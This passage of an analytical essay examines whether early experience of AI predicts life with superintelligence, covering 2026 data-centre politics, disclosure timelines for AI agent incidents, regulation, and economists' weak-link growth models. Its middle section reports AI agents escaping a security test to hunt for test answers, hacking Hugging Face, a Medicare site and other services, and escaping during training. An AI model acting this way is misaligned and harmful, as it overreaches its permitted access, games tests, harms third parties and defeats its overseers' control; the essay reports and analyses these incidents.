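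Texas's pause on permits was less drastic than it sounded. ERCOT had already planned some of the audits of up to 300 projects, according to Cobler's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (2026). Policy watchers quoted in Cobler's *Data center audit lacks specifics* (2026) doubted that the audits would curb growth much. The state resumed issuing permits on 16 November, more than three weeks before ERCOT's findings were due. By 28 November, ERCOT had not publicly lifted its own pause on grid connections, so most projects could not get power even if they had a permit.

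Sorting the projects was useful. The companies waiting for a connection had asked for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times Texas's record demand. In September ERCOT put 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first group study. Even the top tier equals almost three-quarters of the record. The Texas utility commission's staff have since drafted a standard contract that would make large users pay the full cost of their grid connections. Households would then not have to pay for the new lines, but a power shortage would still raise prices for everyone.

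Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers wrote stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Data centres may not have decided the race, since Cawley reports that they were not a priority for most voters nationally.

Institutions have handled data centres better than any other way AI has reached people uninvited. Data centres take years to plan and build, neighbours know about them in advance, and officials have the legal power to refuse them. TechRadar reports that more than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned them, and that New York's governor ordered a one-year pause. President Donald Trump wrote that only communities that want to be "backwards and poor" should turn them away, but he hasn't been able to stop local governments from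 doing so. The restrictions may deprive towns of jobs and tax revenue, but they show that people who object to this part of the AI boom can slow it down.

### Agents that attacked outsiders

Local governments had months or years to respond to data centres. The AI agents that attacked other organisations in 2026 finished within days, and in most cases nobody outside the AI companies knew about the attacks until months later.

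Between 9 and 13 July, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they seemed to be looking for the test's answers, and that the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently linked to such tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, and by the end of the month it had disclosed that the agents had also accessed four other services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).

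The damage was small, partly because of people. Hugging Face's own security staff spotted the attack. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agents were still pursuing a task that humans had set and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. But OpenAI could do that only once it knew about the attack. The agents also apparently sought little from Hugging Face beyond test answers. If they had been looking for something that many customers kept there, the same failure would have affected far more people.

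Safeguards also hindered the defenders. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told a conference in Helsinki that safety restrictions on commercial AI models blocked his company's attempt to use them to analyse the attack. The company had to switch to an open model that it could adapt and run itself, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

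Australia's experience was worse, although the agent did even less damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages. On 19 June an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening.

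The break-in and the shutdown were 88 days apart. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in and another 29 to tell Services Australia, which took five more to confirm the problem and act. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute to hear about it. The website held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal records. That was luck, because the agent's task had led it to a statistics site rather than one holding patients' files.

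Several other incidents came to light just as slowly. The dates below come from IBTimes UK, Information Age and the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

| Incident | First day | Days until public | How it came out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 9 July | 7 | Hugging Face detected it |
| Claude sends Philadelphia police a false murder tip | 18 July | 83 | Anthropic reported it |
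| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare site | 19 June | 97 | OpenAI reviewed old runs |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | May | At least 110 | The Wall Street Journal asked Google |
| Unidentified agents try to hack a Canadian government site | 28 May | 123 | Transluce, an AI research lab, found it |

The only incident discovered quickly was found by a victim that was itself an AI company with a capable security team. Transluce could not say for certain whose agents had tried to hack the Canadian site, though it thought their behaviour resembled that of OpenAI's. Companies also run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to monitor them, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. The public list of incidents is therefore probably incomplete. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost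 control of its agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested that claim, and losing control does not always mean a successful attack.

OpenAI has improved since July. On 16 September it published rules for disclosing incidents, which Australian officials understood to mean that it would publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Had it followed that schedule in August, Australians would have known about the Medicare breach before the end of the month. OpenAI has also noticed at least one problem sooner. Earlier problems had taken days or weeks to notice, but when an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, the company detected it within minutes, according to the complaint. The run still continued for two hours before a person stepped in.

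### Pauses and laws

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, is the clearest case of an institution acting before the public was harmed. The company gave up a model more capable than its predecessor and, according to Financiarul, also suspended training of its most advanced systems that autumn. No law required these expensive decisions. However, OpenAI alone decided when the risk was low enough to continue, and outsiders could not check its reasons. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

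That launch came 75 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, less time than OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The two events are separate, but they show how small g has become. If an institution needs three months to notice a problem with a model, the company will often have already replaced that model.

Legislatures are much slower. The European Union postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028. In the United States, California's frontier AI law has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Members of Congress are still debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful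 models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The White House got the major AI companies to sign an agreement on developing AI responsibly, but it is not binding, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

Courts can act without new laws, though they do so after the harm is done. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and wants the court to impose penalties and order it to test its models safely. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted it failed to monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. The company replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported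 similar incidents, which supports OpenAI's objection but is also a reason for rules that cover all of these companies.

Australia has moved fastest towards such rules. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the Medicare breach on 24 September. On 10 November he promised mandatory safeguards, compulsory reporting of security breaches and a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model.

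Forty-seven days from disclosure to a detailed plan is quick for a government, and Albanese had already announced national AI standards in July, before he knew of the breach. But parliament will not receive the bill until 2027, at least six months after the break-in. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models. Until the law passes, the country depends on companies reporting their own failures. Police have not opened a criminal investigation, saying nobody had formally reported a crime.

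Institutions in Australia and California are learning from a failure, which is a kind of adaptation, but neither place had working rules for runaway agents when the agents got out. The response has been fast enough so far only because the agents did little harm. Albanese made a similar point when he called the direct effects of the breach minor and warned that an incident elsewhere might be more serious.

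According to HotHardware, Quinnipiac's March poll found that 74% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI and 76% thought businesses were not open enough about how they use it, both slightly more than a year earlier. In the September poll that Cawley describes, likely voters split 42% to 40% over which party they trusted more on AI. With the parties almost level on an issue that few voters put first, neither has much to gain from rushing a law through Congress. Data centres are different because their neighbours will turn up at county meetings, whereas almost nobody in Australia would have noticed the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not sent its email.

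## Whether early experience predicts the experience of superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI expect life with superintelligence to feel manageable largely because life since 2022 has felt manageable while AI improved very fast. That is an extrapolation, and it is easier to judge as a list of premises:

1. Most people found the years from 2022 to 2026 manageable.
2. AI's abilities grew enormously in those years.
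3. Inertia in habits, firms and law kept people from feeling most of that growth.
4. The same inertia will still operate when AI is far more capable.

If all four hold, most people should find superintelligence manageable too.

The first two are fairly safe. Surveys do not show that the population as a whole feels overwhelmed, though pollsters have rarely asked people whether they are coping, and freelance writers and new graduates had a harder time than most. By METR's measure, the length of tasks AI can handle grew more than 270-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview.

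The claim about inertia supports the forecast but also weakens it. If habits, firms and laws kept most of AI's new ability from reaching people, then people have not yet had to cope with that ability. AI assisted about 6% of American work hours in May 2026, so the record covers life with limited use of AI. It is evidence that inertia has been strong, but not of whether people could cope if it gave way. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the inertia lasting.

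### The case that inertia will last

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton University researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society, and divides a technology's path into society into four stages. Narayanan illustrates these stages with language models in a talk of the same title. Researchers develop the models, companies build products such as code editors on them, individuals start making simple apps with those products, and only then do people and organisations adapt more deeply.

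Better models shorten only the beginning of this process. Suppose it takes one year to develop a new model, one to turn it into a product, three for an office's staff to learn to use it well, and five to change the office's procedures, its contracts and the regulations it works under. Even if developing the model took no time, the whole process would take nine years instead of ten.

Some of the delay happens before a product is ready. In a debate published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to fail in real conditions before they can improve. Developers must wait for those failures, and the public may not want to be test subjects.

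Past technologies fit this account. Factories were slow to electrify, as Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee in June. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. They repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it up, because earlier technologies had already made the easy gains. In law and scientific research, competition can cancel out any remaining gains, since a lawyer who drafts twice as fast may face an opponent who does the same.

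In September 2025 they restated their view in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if its abilities kept growing rapidly, so they told readers not to treat a disappointing model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. They said the world in 2027 would look pretty much like it did in 2025. In late 2026 that forecast was holding up well for most people's daily routines but badly for software developers, whose work had changed more in one winter than in the several years before.

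Altman cannot use this defence as it stands, because Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on its definition. They are forecasting life with powerful AI that people can still control. They also don't use "normal" to mean calm or predictable, and they admit that AI companions and cases of "AI psychosis" surprised most observers.

They also now think the sense that AI is arriving like a tsunami has a real cause, though they used to dismiss it as a cognitive bias. In the 1990s, expensive computers and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet before they had to decide much about it. A new AI tool becomes available to everyone on the same day, and people have to keep deciding whether to use it while others warn them that they will fall behind. Diffusion can therefore feel fast even when inertia in firms and law keeps it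 slow.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to a critic, presents its view as a prescription as much as a prediction. It separates two arguments. The first is that AI will affect jobs slowly because building products, changing workflows and satisfying regulators take time. The second, about dangerous misuse, depends on governments investing heavily in resilience, meaning defences spread across society. The paper acknowledges that many readers accept the economic argument and doubt the rest. Slow adoption could keep most people in their jobs without protecting them from an attack.

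### Weak links

Economists have a different reason to expect slow change. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to do some of the work, such as deciding which matrix the computer should invert.

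Economists call that remaining human step a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, traces the idea to the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986, cold weather made the shuttle's rubber seals brittle, and it was lost despite the quality of its other parts.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) expresses the idea as a formula for output, Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines complete. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.

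They applied the model to American business since 1950 and found that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950 and had only improved them at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain.

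The weak point is how they measured automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halve the resulting automation rates, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve across American business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The weak-links argument doesn't depend on these numbers, but their forecasts do, which makes the forecasts less secure.

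### The bottleneck arithmetic

A simple case shows how much a few remaining human tasks can limit output. A worker makes a product that requires a fixed mix of tasks, and each unit takes her an hour. AI takes over tasks that filled a share s of that hour, at almost no cost, and the rest take as long as before. Each unit now takes her 1 − s hours, so she can make 1/(1 − s) times as many in the same time.

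| Share of the work AI does almost free | Most that output can reach, 1/(1 − s) | Jones and Tonetti's formula, σ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | 1.1 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times |

The middle column shows the maximum gain only if the mix of tasks stays fixed and nobody gets faster at the remaining ones. It also assumes that AI's work needs no checking and that everyone whose time AI frees can do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it. A paralegal cannot retrain as a nurse in a week, so real gains would often be smaller. They could be larger if people changed the mix, for example by meeting on a nearly free video call instead of flying.

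The last column comes from Jones and Tonetti, who calculate the gain as (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the automated tasks' share of total costs. They hold the output of the remaining tasks constant, which assumes that the workers AI replaces add nothing elsewhere. If infinitely productive AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. If displaced workers could add to the output of the remaining tasks in proportion to their old pay, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 80%.

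The answer also depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.3, free software would add under 1% to output, because software accounts for only about 2% of the economy. If σ is 0.75, automating all cognitive work would more than triple output, and if it is 1, the gain would be infinite. One study that the two economists cite estimates σ between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5, which is somewhat less restrictive than their baseline.

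Even with strong bottlenecks, AI could transform an economy. If people still did 1% of the work, the economy could be a hundred times richer by the simple formula, or seven times richer by Jones and Tonetti's. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of the arguments for and against runaway growth, called the bottleneck objection "relatively weak" for this reason. It concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was about as likely as not if AI automated nearly everything. Bottlenecks are more likely to delay the large gains than to keep them small.

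### Why a long flat stretch fits both futures

When AI's share of the work rises from zero to 9%, output increases by at most 10%, but the same nine-point rise from 90% to 99% can increase output tenfold.

Suppose AI reaches a 9% share in two countries after four years, raising output by about 2.4% a year in both. In one, the share stalls at 30% because the remaining work is physical or legally reserved for people, and output ends up 43% higher. In the other, the share reaches 99%, and output ends up a hundred times higher. Even a statistician with perfect data from the first four years could not tell the two countries apart.

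The flat part may be flatter than this, because tasks within a job depend on one another. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, examines jobs in which doing one task makes people better at the next. For example, a lawyer may read every contract herself because reading prepares her to negotiate. Automating the first few tasks in a group of linked tasks adds little or nothing to output, since workers keep doing some of them by hand. Automating the rest adds more, because the firm can then adopt the machines fully.

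Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in simulations of the whole economy. In one set, AI continues the trend of American business since 1950, and by 2060 incomes are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its present rate. They also extended this history under different assumptions about how many tasks machines can take over. Growth eventually falls to about half a per cent a year if people must always do 3% of tasks, and explodes if machines can do every task, but the paths are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years".

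In a second set, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need a person, the model's incomes become infinite before 2060, at which point its equations no longer describe anything real. The economists who make the most careful case for a slow start also describe a possible break within the lifetimes of most people now alive. They regard the two sets as extremes and expect something in between.

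Others disagree with Jones and Tonetti in both directions. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn each task from data. When tasks are complements, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, automation advances roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. If machines take over five more percentage points of the work between the first year and the second, the next five take two years and the five after that take four, so humans keep doing some tasks for a long time. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because automation would arrive sooner than Jones allows. The experience of the last few years is consistent with either view.

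### Ways around slow institutions

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the weak-link model contains little that is specific to AI. He argues that until recently, most gains from AI depended on someone thinking to ask, reading the reply and acting on it, so AI could spread no faster than people changed their habits. He suggests adding to the model "digital workers" whose number could grow as fast as companies invested in them. However, Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to take over any task once they do it cheaply enough, so the real disagreement is about how soon AI could do the last tasks left to humans.

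Coey also expects companies to aim their research at whatever is holding them up, whereas the model spreads new ideas evenly across tasks. Software offers some support for this, since AI took on much of the reviewing when human review became the bottleneck at the company that doubled its output of code. Coey admits that his changes are easier to suggest than to model. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues have since built a related model in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

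AI could also spread through new firms. An established insurer has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and persuade its managers before AI changes much, but a competitor run by AI agents from the start has no old procedures to replace. If such firms began with 0.1% of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would have about 3% after five years, and most firms in the industry would still work as they always had. After nine years, the new firms would have about half. The studies of the past four years mostly follow existing firms and workers, so they provide very little evidence about this kind of change.

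New firms would still face some of the old limits. They would need licences, insurance and customers willing to leave a company they know, and courts would want a person to hold responsible. Even an airline that agents ran superbly would still depend on the existing air traffic control system. This route is therefore most likely to bring sudden change to work that people can buy online, one order at a time, as it did for freelance writers.

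AI companies can also remove a barrier for everybody at once. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. AI as Normal Technology cites this figure to show how slowly people adopt even free improvements. But the newsletter also notes that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model by default, so that users didn't have to learn anything. Google did something similar when it put AI summaries above its search results.

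Adapting an organisation to AI takes more than a new default. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit AI into their work, and each engineer can help only a few customers at a time. If agents could do that job, AI would speed up its own spread. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the hardest barriers need collective decisions, such as a change in the law, and that AI cannot remove these by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation builds a better one.

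In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman calls the current use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of that process. He also describes robots that could run the supply chain for building more robots, and says that the rate of progress would then "obviously be quite different". These passages are hard to reconcile with his forecast of calm, because inertia in offices and homes would have to absorb faster change.

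The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. The group's members also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about the imminent arrival of superintelligence. The blog post *AI is not normal technology* makes a more modest argument that is harder to answer. It says that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first", but that a gradual start does not show AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet.

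A company has to get many steps right to benefit from AI, and a weak link at any of them can delay it, but someone who wants to do harm needs only one step to fail. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. He concludes that weak links slow the benefits but "may actually speed up the risks". The events of 2026 support this on a small scale, since agents broke into outside systems within days while the institutions meant to deal with them took months. Inertia will probably keep AI from transforming offices overnight, but it is no reason to expect that governments will have time to prepare for attacks.

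### Russell's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken that expects food whenever it sees the man who has fed it every day of its life, until one day he wrings its neck. Russell comments that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have been useful to the chicken.

Russell thought that each repetition makes the next one more probable but never certain. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, a chicken that has been fed every day for n days has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being fed the next day, or about 99% after a hundred days. But the rule assumes that the chance of being fed is unknown and the same every day. The farmer was feeding the chicken in order to eat it, so every meal brought its death nearer.

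A past record supports a forecast when whatever produced the record will keep operating and the record covers the conditions in the forecast. Thirty years of carrying five-tonne trucks is good evidence that a bridge will carry another one tomorrow, but little evidence about whether it can carry a forty-tonne truck, even if the trucks have been getting heavier every year.

Altman's argument is better than the chicken's because he names a cause. People and firms do change slowly, and they did so long before AI. But that inertia may weaken as AI improves. A firm can go years without adopting a tool that would cut its costs by 2%, but if its competitors use AI to charge a tenth of its price, it will have to change or close.

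His image of a smooth exponential curve has a similar weakness. He says the curve always looks flat behind and vertical ahead, but that is true at any point on any exponential curve. If a quantity doubles every year, each year adds as much as all the earlier years together. People who had coped with all the change so far would face the same amount again the next year and twice as much the year after. The flat view backwards is therefore no evidence about when the next step will be too large for people to cope with.

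The calm since 2022 is strong evidence against the forecast by people at Davos of dramatic job losses from 2024, but weak evidence against forecasts of trouble after AI can do nearly everything. Suppose someone thinks a calm future and one with late, steep change are equally likely. She believes the chance of calm between 2022 and 2026 was 95% if the future is calm and 80% if it is steep. After four calm years, she should put the calm future at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. Someone who instead thought a calm future and an immediate shock equally likely, and gave four calm years only a 10% chance if the shock was coming, should now be 90% confident in the calm future. These percentages are invented, but the contrast holds more widely.

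Researchers who study the present data are similarly cautious. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls even the most robust findings weak signals. Bengio and colleagues think progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in useless rules if they act too early but leave society exposed if they wait for proof.

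Forecasters have also been worse at predicting society than at predicting AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted in a 2021 essay what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor consider his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that those about its social effects were mostly wrong even about the direction of change, and he has conceded this. This is a reason to distrust Altman's forecasts as much as confident forecasts of upheaval.

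### The fields that went first

National averages combine the experiences of a few people whose work AI can mostly do with those of many for whom it does little. If superintelligence could do most of nearly everyone's work, the first group's experience would be the better guide to what most people would experience. This group includes some software developers, freelancers who write short texts, people who answered questions on websites, and students with essays to write.

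In these fields, disruption followed once AI could do most of the task, and it came soonest where one person could switch to AI without asking anyone. Inertia seems to have protected almost only people whose work was embedded in organisations.

Weak links appeared in these fields too. At the company whose code output doubled, AI wrote about 90% of the changes by April 2026. If writing changes had been the whole job, output could have risen tenfold under the simple formula. By the same formula, a doubling corresponds to AI doing about half of the job, and the 46% gain that researchers attributed to AI corresponds to about a third. Checking and deciding took up the rest. The number of changes is a crude measure of output, but the direction agrees with Jones and Tonetti.

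For most people who kept their work, the experience was mixed but bearable. The losses fell on people who sold the task itself, while their former customers barely noticed a change. Most people are both buyers and sellers, so if other fields follow this pattern, they will find the change manageable in the fields where they buy, but often not in the field where they sell.

Experience in fields such as programming could lead people to overestimate how fast other fields will change. Programmers work on computers, tests can check much of what they produce, and many of them enjoy trying new tools. None of this is true of nursing or plumbing. The order of tasks also affects how much work people can hand to AI. MIT Sloan describes research comparing lecturers with tutors, who do similar things for their students. A lecturer prepares material in advance, so she can hand a series of steps to AI, while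 a tutor responds to a student throughout the session and has fewer steps to hand over.

A list of fields that AI disrupted is also a biased sample, because it leaves out fields where AI became superhuman and little happened. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but people still play chess, and they still pay to watch it because they want to see a person play. Childcare and live music may survive for similar reasons, whatever AI can do.

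A fairer test would pick the fields before seeing the results. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on standard tests, into a system that warns when agents cross the threshold for large effects in a particular field. Test accuracy alone would not identify that point. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues have proposed measuring agents' reliability separately because it lags behind accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

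The first fields that AI disrupted may also make the future look easier than it will be. AI disrupted each one while the rest of the economy carried on as usual, and it was roughly as good as a competent person at the tasks involved, not far better than the best. A translator who lost her customers in 2023 could look for work that AI had hardly touched. If AI did most of the work in many fields at once, she would be competing for what remained with accountants, programmers and designers who had lost their work in the same year.
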